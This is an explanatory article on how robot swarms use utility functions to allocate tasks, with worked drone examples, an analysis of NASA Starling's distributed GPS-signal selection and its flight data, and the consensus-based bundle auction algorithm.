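# Utility functions for autonomous swarms: how a group of machines weighs costs and rewards, and whether it does what its operators intend

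## What a utility function tells a swarm to do

A robot swarm is a group of machines that coordinate their actions to achieve a common goal, usually without a central controller. Its units may be drones, rovers, boats or satellites, and one swarm can mix several kinds. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that experts disagree about how many machines make a swarm, with some accepting two and others wanting at least forty. Collaboration matters more than numbers. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each drone separately, so the show may not count as a swarm.

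People still have to give the swarm its goal, and one way is to use a utility function, a formula that scores each thing the swarm might do, with higher numbers for better options. The formula for the swarm as a whole is called the system objective. It adds up rewards, which are things the operators want more of, such as ground mapped or signals detected, and subtracts costs such as energy or time. Each term has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. The machines then look for the course of action with the highest total.

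Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, give a simple utility formula for one robot and one task. The robot's utility is the quality it expects to achieve minus the resources it expects to use, with both measured on a common scale. If one robot expects a quality of 20 and resource use of 10, and another expects 15 and 5, both have a utility of 10, though an operator who needs an accurate map might well prefer the first. The formula may include any calculation that produces a single number, so that the machines can rank the candidates.

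### Three drones and four sites

Suppose three survey drones share four sites. One visit is enough to survey a site, so a second visit adds nothing. A drone may also stay at its base, for no cost and no reward.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first visit | 12 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Travel cost, drone 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Travel cost, drone 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
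| Travel cost, drone 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The system objective is the total value of the sites that at least one drone visits, minus the drones' total travel cost, which has a weight of 1.

If each drone picks the site with the highest value after subtracting its own travel, all three fly to site A. Drone 1 would get 10 from A or at most 6 elsewhere, drone 2 would get 9 from A or 7 from B, and drone 3 would get 8 from A or 5 from C. The swarm collects A's value only once but makes three trips, so its total is 12 − (2 + 3 + 4) = 3. Sending drone 1 to A, drone 2 to B and drone 3 to C gives 28 − 6 = 22, the highest possible total.

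Each drone in the first plan correctly maximised its unit utility, the function that a single unit works to increase, but that function left out the other two drones. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, make the same point with rush-hour traffic. Every driver tries to arrive soon, and the road jams even though the system objective is the sum of the drivers' utilities. Rules that hold some drivers back, such as metering lights, would improve traffic as a whole.

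A better unit utility for the drones is the marginal contribution, which is the system objective with a unit included minus its value without that unit. When all three drones head for A, removing drone 3 would raise the total from 3 to 7, so its marginal contribution is −4. The drones then reconsider one at a time, each choosing the destination where it contributes most. Drone 3 switches to C, where it adds 5. Drone 2 switches to B, where it adds 7, and drone 1 stays at A. This brings the total to 22 without any drone comparing whole plans.

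But the total depends on which drone reconsiders first. If drone 1 does, it leaves for B. Drone 2 can then do no better than C or D, drone 3 keeps A, and the total stays at 17 because no drone can improve on this by moving alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium.

Changing the weights can also change the plan. If someone decides that flying should count for more and raises the weight on travel from 1 to 4, drone 3's trip to C is worth 7 − 8 = −1. The best plan then leaves drone 3 at the base, even though the sites and distances are the same.

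### Too many plans to check

With four sites and the option of staying put, each drone has five choices, so three drones have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint plans. A computer can score all of them immediately. In general, n units with m options each have m to the power n joint plans, a number that grows exponentially with n. Ten drones with the same five choices have almost 10 million plans. Twenty have about 95 trillion, which would take three years to score at a million plans a second, and thirty would take about 30 million years. The largest problem simulated in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, Butler and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 robots and 500 tasks, and the number of possible assignments has about 2,700 digits.

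A problem can have a huge number of possible plans and still be easy to solve. A method from the 1950s finds the best assignment without checking most of the possibilities, provided that each task needs exactly one robot, each robot does one task, and the total score is the sum of the scores for each robot and its task. Gerkey and Matarić solved random cases with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on an ordinary processor of the time. The drone example is one of these easy problems because the best plan never sends two drones to one site.

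The shortcut fails when tasks need teams, robots need schedules, or the value of one robot's task depends on what the others are doing. Gerkey and Matarić show that such problems are generally NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

Marginal contributions can also be a poor guide when a task needs a team. In an example from Martin and colleagues, a single drone brings a rescue mission no benefit, a drone with a ground vehicle brings 100, and a second drone raises that to 120. The second drone shows diminishing returns, where an addition is worth less the more is already there. The ground vehicle shows the reverse, because it adds 100 after the first drone added nothing. A drone that calculates the value of joining alone finds a travel cost and no benefit, so it stays away and the rescue never starts.

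In simulations with 50 robots and 25 tasks, a method in which robots joined teams one at a time, based on their marginal contribution, reached about 72 percent of the best total found. Martin and colleagues' method reached 99.6 percent. It divides the problem into clusters of at most six robots and three tasks, solves each cluster exactly, then dissolves the clusters and forms new ones. Each robot stays in the same cluster as its current task, so the total never falls from one round to the next. The method can still get stuck when an improvement would require more robots to move at once than a cluster can hold.

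One computer could do all these calculations. A central planner can trade one unit's interests against another's for the good of the whole swarm, which *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes as the main advantage of central control. Gerkey and Matarić thought central control was likely the better choice for simple assignment problems with fewer than about 200 robots. But the planner must keep working, stay within reach of every unit, and have enough computing power for all of them. These conditions are not guaranteed when units are far apart or often out of contact.

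Designers therefore divide the work so that each unit searches only its own options, of which a survey drone has five. Wolpert and Tumer describe the resulting problem, which is to choose unit utilities so that units pursuing them also raise the system objective. The same drones, sites and objective produced totals of 3, 17 and 22, depending only on what each drone tried to maximise and which drone moved first.

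### Swarms without a score

A designer can do without a utility function and give each unit fixed rules for responding to what it senses nearby. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten small drones outdoors this way. Each drone responds to only two neighbours, and two settings control how strongly it turns to match their heading and how strongly it turns towards them. The drones mill about in a loose cluster when matching is weak and fly as a school in one direction when it is strong. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reserves the term "emergent behaviour" for group patterns of this kind, which no single robot's program or central controller specifies.

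Such rules are easy for the machines to follow but hard to design, because the designer has to work out what the group will do from what each member does. Verdoucq and colleagues had to map this by experiment, running ten simulations for every pair of settings on a grid and then flying drones in the field. The swarm changed from a cluster to a school at a matching strength of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation but 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors. In simulation, twenty drones needed substantially stronger matching than ten to align equally well. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for relating individual rules to group behaviour.

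*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) notes that designing swarm software by hand often relies on trial and error. In automatic design, an optimisation program tries many versions of the control software and keeps the one that scores best on a performance measure. The score is used before the mission, and the robots carry only the resulting rules.

The other common approach is a library of preset behaviours. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used one in the field experiments of its Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an operator turns a mission plan into ready-made tactics, and the software breaks each tactic down into simpler actions for individual robots. In November 2021 one user controlled 174 vehicles this way, 84 in the air and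 90 on the ground.

The designer of a library has to foresee the situations the swarm will meet and write a behaviour for each. That makes the swarm's actions easier to predict, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that libraries become hard to use in complex missions, or when something happens that no behaviour covers.

A utility function handles surprises better than fixed rules or libraries do. If a storm closes site C, the same formula, with that site removed, sends drone 3 to D for a total of 18, and nobody needs to have written a "site C closed" behaviour. But the designer has to foresee everything that matters about an outcome and put a number on it, such as how many units of battery a hectare of mapped ground is worth. A designer using fixed rules or libraries can skip that question.

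Designers can also combine the approaches. A tactic from a library can contain a utility function, and a drone that chooses its destination by score can avoid collisions by a fixed rule.

### Valuing and agreeing

A utility function determines which of two outcomes is better, but it does not make the units hold the same information or choose the same plan. That requires consensus, a process by which units come to hold the same value, whether a measurement, a winning bid, a plan or a chosen option. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that one could think of utility functions as a generalisation of consensus algorithms, since both can coordinate a group. But either can fail without the other failing, as the example of the survey drones shows.

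Suppose that all three drones use the same system objective, but drone 3 has lost contact with drone 1 and lists it as out of action. Drone 3 therefore plans for two drones, and the best such plan sends drone 2 to B and drone 3 to A. Drones 1 and 2 correctly list all three as working, and they fly to A and B. Site A gets two visits and C gets none, so the total is 13 where 22 was possible. Drone 3's wrong information about drone 1 caused the loss, even though all three drones valued outcomes identically. The drones could also fail even with perfect contact, if they all vote to fly to A and score 3.

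A swarm may use an objective, a procedure for reaching agreement, or both. A flock whose members turn to match their neighbours can settle on a common heading with no objective in its software. A central planner can maximise an objective and send the results to the units without any negotiation among them. Many designs need both an objective to compare the options and a procedure for agreeing on the result. When such a swarm does badly, it helps to know which of the two is at fault.

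### The question of fit

A swarm can have a sound formula, shared information and the best possible plan, and still not do what its operators want. Suppose the three drones are surveying a river valley after a flood, and each site's value is the area of ground that a visit would map. The plan that scores 22 skips site D, the smallest. An operator who knows that the valley's only inhabited houses are at D would reject that plan, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the formula has no term for people.

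Operational intent is what the people responsible for a mission want it to achieve and avoid, including what they have not written down. Much of it goes unwritten because it seems too obvious to mention, and the rest is difficult to turn into numbers. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that people think and interact in language that is hard to codify in mathematics. Gerkey and Matarić insist that the utility calculation include every relevant aspect of the robots and their surroundings, and they warn that the effects of an omission can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* notes that designers generally assume the software with the highest score also carries out the mission satisfactorily.

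That assumption holds only if the objective matches the operators' intent. Better search cannot ensure this match, because a swarm that maximises the wrong formula more efficiently still reaches a plan nobody wanted, only faster. Assessing a particular swarm means asking who chose the terms and weights, what they left out, and whether anyone would notice a mismatch before the machines acted on it.

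## Satellites that divide up measurements: NASA's Starling mission

NASA's Starling mission consists of four satellites, each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes, which launched in July 2023 to test ways for spacecraft to work as a group. In one experiment, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, the satellites, not operators on the ground, chose which GPS signals to monitor, and no satellite was in charge of the others. Each satellite had the same utility function, or system objective, and used it once a second to plan for the whole group.

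One of the survey drones in the earlier example ruined a good plan because it had wrong information about another drone. Starling's flight records show how often real machines with the same objective end up with different plans, and how much worse the results are when they do.

### Which signals to monitor

GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres and Starling at about 575, so a signal from GPS to Starling crosses the upper ionosphere, where radiation from the Sun has knocked electrons loose from atoms. These electrons delay a radio signal by an amount that depends on its frequency. A receiver that picks up two frequencies from the same GPS satellite can compare the delays and estimate how many electrons lie along the path.

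*Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, by Adams, Frank and colleagues, describes two strategies for using these measurements. When a feature of the ionosphere is large and fairly uniform, the satellites should explore by monitoring as many different GPS signals as they can. When a feature is small and short-lived, they should exploit by concentrating on the signals with the highest electron counts, so that several satellites record the feature from different positions. The team planned to explore over the equator and exploit over the poles, where small patches of dense plasma drift past.

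Each Starling satellite usually has 10 to 20 GPS satellites in view and can receive all of them, according to *The Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA)* (Adams and Frank, 2024). To make the satellites choose, the team used software to limit how many signals, or channels, each one could select, typically to four. This artificial limit represents real limits on other missions, such as a camera that can point in only one direction at a time.

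### Three rewards and two weights

A joint plan on Starling is a list of the channels that every satellite will monitor. Cramer, Cellucci and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Testing of Autonomous Distributed Space Systems*, give a system objective equivalent to this:

total = α × Σᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ [β eᵢⱼ + (1 − β) xᵢⱼ] + (1 − α) × Σⱼ r cⱼ

Here i stands for a Starling satellite and j for a GPS satellite that at least one Starling satellite can see. The term oᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan has i monitor j, and 0 otherwise. The term cⱼ is 1 if enough Starling satellites monitor j. The number that counts as enough is a setting, with a minimum of one. The remaining letters are the rewards.

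| Reward | What earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explore (e) | One satellite monitors one GPS satellite; the reward grows with the distance between them | α × β |
| Exploit (x) | One satellite monitors one GPS satellite; the reward grows with the electron count | α × (1 − β) |
| Coverage (r) | Enough satellites monitor a GPS satellite; the reward is a constant that the group earns once | 1 − α |

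Both α (alpha) and β (beta) lie between 0 and 1. Alpha sets the weight of the explore and exploit rewards relative to coverage, and beta divides that weight between exploring and exploiting. For each satellite i, the sum of oᵢⱼ over all the GPS satellites cannot exceed the number of channels on satellite i.

Only the coverage reward makes each satellite's best choices depend on what the others choose. It has diminishing returns, which spreads their choices out. If alpha is 1, coverage drops out, and each satellite can fill its channels with its own highest rewards whatever the others do. The explore reward, despite its name, does little to spread the choices out. The Starling satellites flew roughly 60 to 100 kilometres apart, and the GPS satellites are some 20,000 kilometres or more away, so every Starling satellite measures nearly the same distances and ranks them in nearly the same order.

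A small example shows how alpha determines whether satellites track different signals or the same one. Two satellites have one channel each, and both can see the same two signals. Beta is 0, so explore rewards do not count. The exploit reward is 1.0 for the first signal and 0.2 for the second, and the coverage reward is 1.

If both satellites monitor the first signal, they collect two exploit rewards of 1.0 and one coverage reward. The total is 2α + (1 − α), which is 1 + α. If they split, they collect exploit rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, plus two coverage rewards. The total is then 1.2α + 2(1 − α), which is 2 − 0.8α. The two totals are equal when 1.8α = 1, or α is about 0.56.

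| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitor the first signal | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| One monitors each signal | 1.60 | 1.52 |

So raising alpha from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the second signal unmonitored. The alpha at which this happens also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the coverage reward were 2 instead of 1, the satellites would keep dividing the signals between them until alpha reached about 0.71. The software therefore rescales the explore and exploit rewards to a common range, and the designers chose a coverage constant of similar size. Otherwise, an alpha of 0.5 would not balance the rewards evenly.

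Because coverage is a reward and not a rule, the swarm can give it up for enough of another reward. Kempa, Cramer and Frank (2022), in *Swarm Mentality*, measured this effect in a simulation by writing coverage as a rule and checking it separately. The rule required each visible GPS satellite to be monitored by at least one Starling satellite within five time steps. With the objective set to balance coverage against interesting features, the swarm covered 93 percent of the signals on average but satisfied the rule only 82 percent of the time. An operator cannot tell from the total score why the swarm broke the rule. Kempa and colleagues note that a breach may be acceptable if the satellites left a signal to observe a feature, but that it may also result from missing or inaccurate data.

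### One second of planning

The software repeats this cycle every second. Each satellite measures the electron content along the paths to the GPS satellites it can see and turns the measurements into explore and exploit rewards. It broadcasts its rewards to the other satellites by radio and receives theirs. It then puts all the rewards into the objective, finds the joint plan with the highest total, and follows its own part of that plan.

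The search is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which the score is a weighted sum and some of the quantities must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Three satellites that each have four channels and see the same 12 GPS satellites have 495 possible selections apiece and about 121 million joint plans. A general-purpose solver can rule out many plans at once. Adams and colleagues chose such a solver over a faster one built for a single problem, because the problem changes whenever a GPS satellite comes into view or drops out.

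The Starling satellites exchange only inputs and do not need to negotiate over the plan. Drones that bid for tasks, by contrast, exchange offers until they agree on the winners. If all the satellites have the same inputs, objective and solver, they will compute the same plan. Adams and Frank use "distributed consensus" for the moment when every satellite has the same information. The flight papers use "consensus" for the result that should follow, when every satellite has the same plan.

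The satellites need the same solver as well as the same objective, because two plans can tie. In the example with alpha at 0.5, the satellites can split the signals in two ways, and both score 1.60. If each satellite broke the tie by giving itself the first signal, both would monitor it and the total would fall to 1.50. Identical software that breaks ties by a fixed procedure avoids this.

The arrangement has no leader whose failure would stop the other satellites, and it needs only one exchange of messages per plan. But each satellite has to repeat the whole group's calculation. It also needs current data from all the others, a requirement that proved hard to meet.

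### How often the plans matched

The most detailed published flight data cover 01:14:57 to 02:50:38 on 22 March 2024. Three satellites took part, with four channels each. Miller, Adams and colleagues (2024) explain in *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* that the fourth satellite, Starling-1, had a radio fault and never received the software it needed.

Adams and colleagues analysed 2,709 time steps from this period. At one step a second, these cover only about 45 of the 96 minutes, presumably because the team had not yet received all the recorded data. All three satellites had identical plans in 893 steps (33 percent). In 689 of these steps, the plan also covered every GPS satellite in view (77 percent of the steps with matching plans and 25 percent of all steps).

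Full coverage was sometimes impossible, because three Starling satellites with four channels each can monitor only 12 signals. At 01:14:58, 13 GPS satellites were in view, so no plan could have covered them all. At 01:16:08 there were exactly 12, and the plan assigned each to a different channel. Starling-3 could not see two of them, so the plan assigned those to the other Starling satellites. Full coverage may have been impossible in some of the 204 steps where the plans matched but coverage was incomplete, and in those steps the planner did nothing wrong.

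Before launch, Cramer and colleagues had simulated four satellites with three channels each, using measurements from an earlier European mission. The satellites' plans matched in about 96 percent of time steps when explore rewards made up all or half of the mix, and in 71 percent when only exploit rewards counted. Coverage was complete in at least 96 percent of steps in every run. The simulated task was easier than the real one because, for parts of the run, only four or five GPS satellites were in view for the 12 channels to cover. In flight, the 12 channels were barely enough, so when one GPS satellite appeared or vanished, the solver often had to reassign several others.

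Miller and colleagues report a result that looks much better. When their plans stopped matching, the satellites took 2.04 seconds on average to return to a common plan, and 46 seconds at worst. The project's goal was five minutes. SpaceNews' *NASA boosts science objectives for Starling swarm* (2025) gives a range of two to six seconds.

This is consistent with the 33 percent, because satellites that lose agreement every few seconds can recover quickly each time and still spend most of their time without it. The two figures may be the same measurement. The data contain 1,816 steps without matching plans and 892 intervals between one matching step and the next, and 1,816 divided by 892 is 2.04. If the team calculated the average this way, it includes many intervals of zero, where the plans still matched a second later, and actual interruptions lasted longer than two seconds on average.

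### Why satellites with one objective disagreed

Adams and colleagues list several causes of disagreement: changes in the radio network, the set of visible GPS satellites, the rewards, and the software's settings. Any of these changes can happen partway through a time step, after one satellite has started planning with the old data but before another has started planning.

In one episode, a change in visibility led the Starling satellites to produce different plans. At 01:14:58 Starling-3 had 11 GPS satellites in view. A second later it had lost four of them, while the lists of visible GPS satellites on Starling-2 and Starling-4 had not changed. Starling-3 then began to recover the missing signals, but the Starling satellites' plans continued to differ for two more seconds. The plans matched again at 01:15:02, once the lists had held steady for two steps.

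Another disagreement came at 01:19:07, after four seconds of identical plans. The numbers are those of the GPS satellites.

| | Channels for Starling-2 | Channels for Starling-3 | Channels for Starling-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on Starling-2 and Starling-4 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Plan on Starling-3 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 9, 14, 21, 22 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |

Starling-3's plan replaced GPS satellite 3 with satellite 22, and this small change reassigned satellite 8 from Starling-3 to Starling-4. But Starling-4 was working from the other plan, which assigned satellite 8 to Starling-3. If each Starling spacecraft followed its own plan, none of them monitored satellite 8 during that second, although both plans included it.

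Such a mix-up can reduce the total reward by more than the change that triggered it would have added. In the earlier two-satellite example, with alpha at 0.5, suppose satellite 1 has exploit rewards of 1.0 and 0.2 for the two signals, and satellite 2 has 1.0 and 0.3. The best plan puts satellite 1 on the first signal and satellite 2 on the second, for a total of 1.65. Then satellite 1's reward for the second signal rises to 0.5, and the best plan is for them to swap signals, for a total of 1.75. If satellite 2 receives the new value a second late, satellite 1 moves to the second signal while satellite 2 is still there. Neither monitors the first signal, which is the stronger one, and the total for that second is 0.9. They would have scored 1.65 if both had ignored the new measurement.

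At 01:19:07 one of the plans was also invalid, because it assigned a GPS satellite that was not in view. The software corrected this a second later. The objective allows a satellite to monitor only the GPS satellites on its visibility list, so the likeliest explanation is that the solver worked from a list that was wrong or out of date. It could have found the highest-scoring plan for those inputs and still produced one that the satellites could not carry out. (Benz, in *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, mentions a software bug in handling GPS data among the mission's problems, but does not connect it with this plan.)

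Matching plans would not protect against such an error. If three satellites all received the same outdated list, they would compute the same invalid plan, and the team's measure would count that second as a success. Checking whether each assigned signal is really there requires looking at the receiver rather than at the other satellites' plans.

Cramer and colleagues designed the system to work without agreement between satellites. Their list of required characteristics has "No" beside "Consensus required" and "Yes" beside the ability to make decisions on partial information. They considered matching plans desirable, since coordinated satellites can observe an interesting feature at the same time, but each satellite was free to act without a matching plan. This was sensible for the task because a mismatch results in a duplicated or missed measurement for a second or so, whereas satellites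 that waited for identical plans would have sat idle for two-thirds of the steps on 22 March. The same choice would be reckless for a swarm in which a mismatch could put two units on a collision course.

### Electron counts as a stand-in for science

Even identical plans in every time step would not show that the formula selects scientifically valuable measurements. Cramer and colleagues simplified the formula, and they call their way of calculating rewards the "naive implementation". The exploit reward is a rough estimate of the current electron count, adjusted so that it is never negative.

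A receiver's electronics add an error to the measurement, and the error differs between receivers. Scientists normally correct for it on the ground, with plenty of data. The Starling software instead subtracted the first value it recorded for each signal from all the later ones. This is easy to do on board and preserves the rises and falls, but it loses the absolute level. Suppose one signal starts at 40 units and rises to 50, while another starts at 10 and rises to 30. After the subtraction they end at 10 and 20, so the software ranks the second signal higher even though the first passes through more electrons. Cramer and colleagues accepted this because recognising features mattered more to the demonstration than scientific accuracy.

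Even if electron counts were perfectly accurate, rewarding high counts would steer satellites away from the plasma bubbles that form near the equator. Scientists want to see these bubbles, but their density is unusually low. Raising beta over the equator reduces the problem by giving the electron count less weight, but the objective would need another term, for sudden drops in density, to reward satellites for observing bubbles.

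These shortcomings did no harm on Starling because the satellites sent all their GPS data to the ground, regardless of what they had selected. The team could then compare the satellites' choices with the best possible ones, calculated from the full record. This comparison is a good test of the planner but not of the objective, because "best possible" means the highest score on the same formula. To test the objective, the team would have to ask ionosphere researchers which signals they would have picked, or compare what researchers could learn from the selected data with what they could learn from another selection of the same size.

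The flight data from March 2024 also provide little test of the exploit strategy, and Adams and colleagues list experiments on it as future work. Benz says the autonomy experiment reached minimum success but missed its target for reducing the number of commands from the ground.

Caleb Adams, the project manager, told NASA, "We did not tell the spacecraft how to do their science." The team learned only afterwards which signals the satellites had chosen. But people had already decided what the rewards would measure, how much each would count and how many channels a satellite could use. Those decisions determined which choices the software would treat as good.

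### The extended mission

The first phase ended in May 2024, and the team used the extended mission to improve the weakest part of the objective. In February 2025 it uploaded new instructions to make the scientific measurements more accurate, SpaceNews reported. The updated software corrected the electron counts on board and attached a measure of their quality, and the planner could use both. The formula could stay the same because any number can serve as its reward.

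The team also gave the software control of the radios that link the satellites. In tests NASA described in September 2025, when a satellite detected a spike in plasma density, its radio switched on and sent the data to the others, and the group then made a joint observation plan. Radios use a lot of power, so it makes sense to leave them off when there is nothing to report. But under this fixed rule, the satellites use the utility function to compare plans only after one of them has detected a spike. If the detector misses a feature, they never apply the function, however well its weights were chosen.

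The work NASA has reported from 2026 is mainly about navigation. In August NASA announced that Starling had determined its own orbit without GPS, by using its cameras to recognise other satellites and debris. This matters for missions to the Moon and beyond, but it adds no evidence about how satellites choose signals. The mission will continue until at least 2028, according to *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*.

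NASA has also said that a swarm of up to 60 spacecraft is feasible. That figure comes from a ground simulation of a swarm travelling around the Moon, which used flight computers on racks and virtual spacecraft. NASA counts nearly a hundred such tests over two years. The simulated spacecraft were also solving a different problem from Starling's. They had to pair up for radio measurements that would help them work out their positions, with each spacecraft in only one pair at a time, and minimise the total uncertainty. Adams and Frank describe the method of reaching agreement as similar but not identical to Starling's. The published flight figures for choosing GPS signals come from three satellites.

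## Drones that bid for tasks: the consensus-based bundle algorithm

The Starling satellites were certain to compute the same plan only when they all had the same data, and often they didn't. An auction removes that requirement because the drones need each other's bids but not the data behind them. Each drone calculates how much a task would add to the score of its own plan and bids that amount, and the highest bidder gets the task. No money changes hands. The designers have no reason to make a drone bid more than its score, because they write the software for the whole swarm.

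An ordinary auction stops if its auctioneer fails. In *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed the auctioneer and had the drones compare bids with their neighbours until they agreed on the winners. The consensus-based bundle algorithm is their method for drones that each take several tasks, and a bundle is the list of tasks a drone has claimed, in the order it claimed them. Researchers now use the algorithm as a standard baseline. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites, and an experiment with human operators, described later, also used it.

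### How the bidding works

Two drones share three survey tasks, and each can take at most two. A task is worth 2 less to a drone as its second than as its first, because the battery is lower by then.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, as first task | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone 1, as second task | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Drone 2, as first task | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Drone 2, as second task | 6 | 0 | 3 |

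Each drone starts by building a bundle of tasks without communicating with the others. It picks the task that adds most to its score, then the task that adds most once the first is in its bundle. Drone 1 claims task A with a bid of 9 and task B with a bid of 5. Drone 2 claims task A with a bid of 8 and task C with a bid of 3.

The drones then exchange bids. Drone 1 has the higher bid for A, so drone 2 gives A up. Drone 2 also gives up C, although no other drone outbid it there, because it calculated its bid of 3 assuming it would do A first.

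In the second round, drone 2 starts with an empty bundle. Its bids of 8 for A and 2 for B would lose to drone 1's bids of 9 and 5, but C would now be its first task, so it bids 5 for C. Drone 1 changes nothing. After another exchange, both drones list drone 1 as the winner of A and B and drone 2 as the winner of C. The total is 9 + 5 + 5 = 19, the best possible. The next-best assignment, which gives B to drone 1 and the other two tasks to drone 2, scores 18.

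Dropping C and bidding for it again lets drone 2 raise its bid from 3 to 5. Drone 2 would have kept C here even with the old bid, but the update matters if other drones can also do C. If a third drone had bid 4, it would have beaten the old bid and taken C, even though C was now worth 5 to drone 2.

In a larger swarm, most drones cannot contact each other directly, so bids pass from neighbour to neighbour and can arrive late. Each drone therefore records the winner and the winning bid for every task, with timestamps that help it tell which of two conflicting reports is newer.

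Buckman, How and Choi explain in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* why the bidding ends. No drone can beat the highest bid, so once every drone has heard of it, that task is settled. The highest remaining bid then settles another task in the same way, and so on. A central planner would reach the same result by repeatedly awarding whichever task adds most to the total score. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of tasks multiplied by the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two drones that are furthest apart. The diameter is 9 for ten drones in a chain and 1 if all ten are in direct contact with each other.

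### Diminishing returns and the one-half guarantee

This argument depends on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If a list of tasks S is part of a longer list T, and task j is in neither, then j adds at least as much to S as it does to T:

score(S + j) − score(S) ≥ score(T + j) − score(T).

The two survey drones meet this condition because every task loses value when it comes second. If bids could rise as a bundle grew, a drone could take on a minor task and, because of it, outbid the winner of a task that the swarm had already awarded.

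When the scores have diminishing returns, the auction's total is at least half the best possible total. In the simplest case, each drone takes one task. Suppose the auction awards a task to a drone for a score of 10. That award can block at most two pairings in the best plan, one that gives the task to another drone and one that gives the drone another task. Both pairings were still available when the auction made the award, so neither can be worth more than 10. The pairings blocked by each award are therefore worth at most twice that award's score, so the best plan's total is at most twice the auction's.

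The auction can come close to this limit. Suppose drone 1 values task A at 10 and task B at 9, while drone 2 values A at 9 and B at 0. The auction gives A to drone 1 and leaves drone 2 with nothing useful, for a total of 10. Swapping the tasks would give 18. If both 9s were 9.9, the auction would still total 10, while swapping would give 19.8.

Results are usually much better. Whitten, Choi and colleagues report in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* that the algorithm achieved over 90 percent of the best score in simulations. In *Consensus-Based Auctions for Decentralized Task Assignment*, the 2008 master's thesis that presented the algorithm, Brunet found that the version with one task per drone came within 6 percent of the best.

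Besides diminishing returns, the guarantee requires a network in which messages eventually reach every drone and a task list that stays the same until bidding ends. It applies to the plan's value as scored by the drones, so it ensures at least half of the best real outcome only if those scores are accurate.

### What the drones agree on

The drones agree on who won each task and at what bid, but they never check whether a bid was correct. Suppose drone 1's map leaves out a closed stretch of airspace, and the detour makes task A worth 4 to it instead of 9. The auction runs as before and both drones agree on the winners. The calculated total is still 19, but the actual total is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. With the correct figure, drone 1 would have bid for B and left A and C to drone 2, for a total of 18.

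Whitten and colleagues describe this as agreement on the solution rather than on the information behind it. This is an advantage over Starling's method because two drones with different maps can still divide the tasks without overlap. But quick, unanimous agreement is not evidence that the plan is good. In Brunet's simulations of the one-task version, large uncertainty about the environment did not affect how quickly the drones agreed, but it could significantly lower the quality of their plan.

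Nor can a bid reflect anything that the scoring formula omits, such as the inhabited houses in the flooded valley.

### How travel costs break the condition

Ordinary travel costs can violate the requirement of diminishing returns. Suppose a drone sits at the 0 km mark of a straight road, with tasks at 8 km and 9 km. Each task is worth 10, each kilometre flown subtracts 1, and the drone need not return. The far task by itself adds 10 − 9 = 1. If the drone has already taken the near task, the far one is 1 km further on and adds 10 − 1 = 9.

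If a second drone is placed at the 17 km mark, its distances mirror the first drone's. Each drone bids 2 for the task nearer to it and then 9 for the other. When they compare bids, each drone loses its first task to the other's 9. It then has to drop its second task too, because it calculated that bid assuming it would do the first. Both bundles are now empty. If the drones bid in step, the original bids return three rounds later, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Sending one drone to both tasks would have scored 11.

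*Fast Consensus for Fully Distributed Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (Turner, Meng and colleagues, 2018) describes a remedy called bid warping. A drone still uses its true scores to choose tasks, but it caps the bid it shares at the lowest bid already in its bundle. The shared bids then never rise, so the bidding always ends. In the example, each drone now bids 2 for each task. The algorithm breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered drone, so drone 1 takes both tasks and the swarm scores the full 11.

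Bid warping guarantees that the drones agree, but their total score can fall below half of the best possible. If the second drone is replaced with one that can do only the far task, for a score of 3, the new drone's bid of 3 beats drone 1's capped bid of 2, even though the far task would add 9 to drone 1's plan. The total is then 2 + 3 = 5, when 11 was possible. Turner and colleagues report that bid warping still produced better plans than the original algorithm in earlier tests, because designers no longer had to distort the scores that drones use to choose tasks.

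Their own proposal goes further and makes all bids equal, so that the higher-ranked drone wins every conflict. Drones can then use entirely different scoring methods and still reach agreement. In simulations, this allocated more tasks in less time than an extended version of the bundle algorithm. However, the bids no longer show which drone is better suited to a task. In the three-task example, ranking drone 1 first gives the best total, 19, but ranking drone 2 first gives 18.

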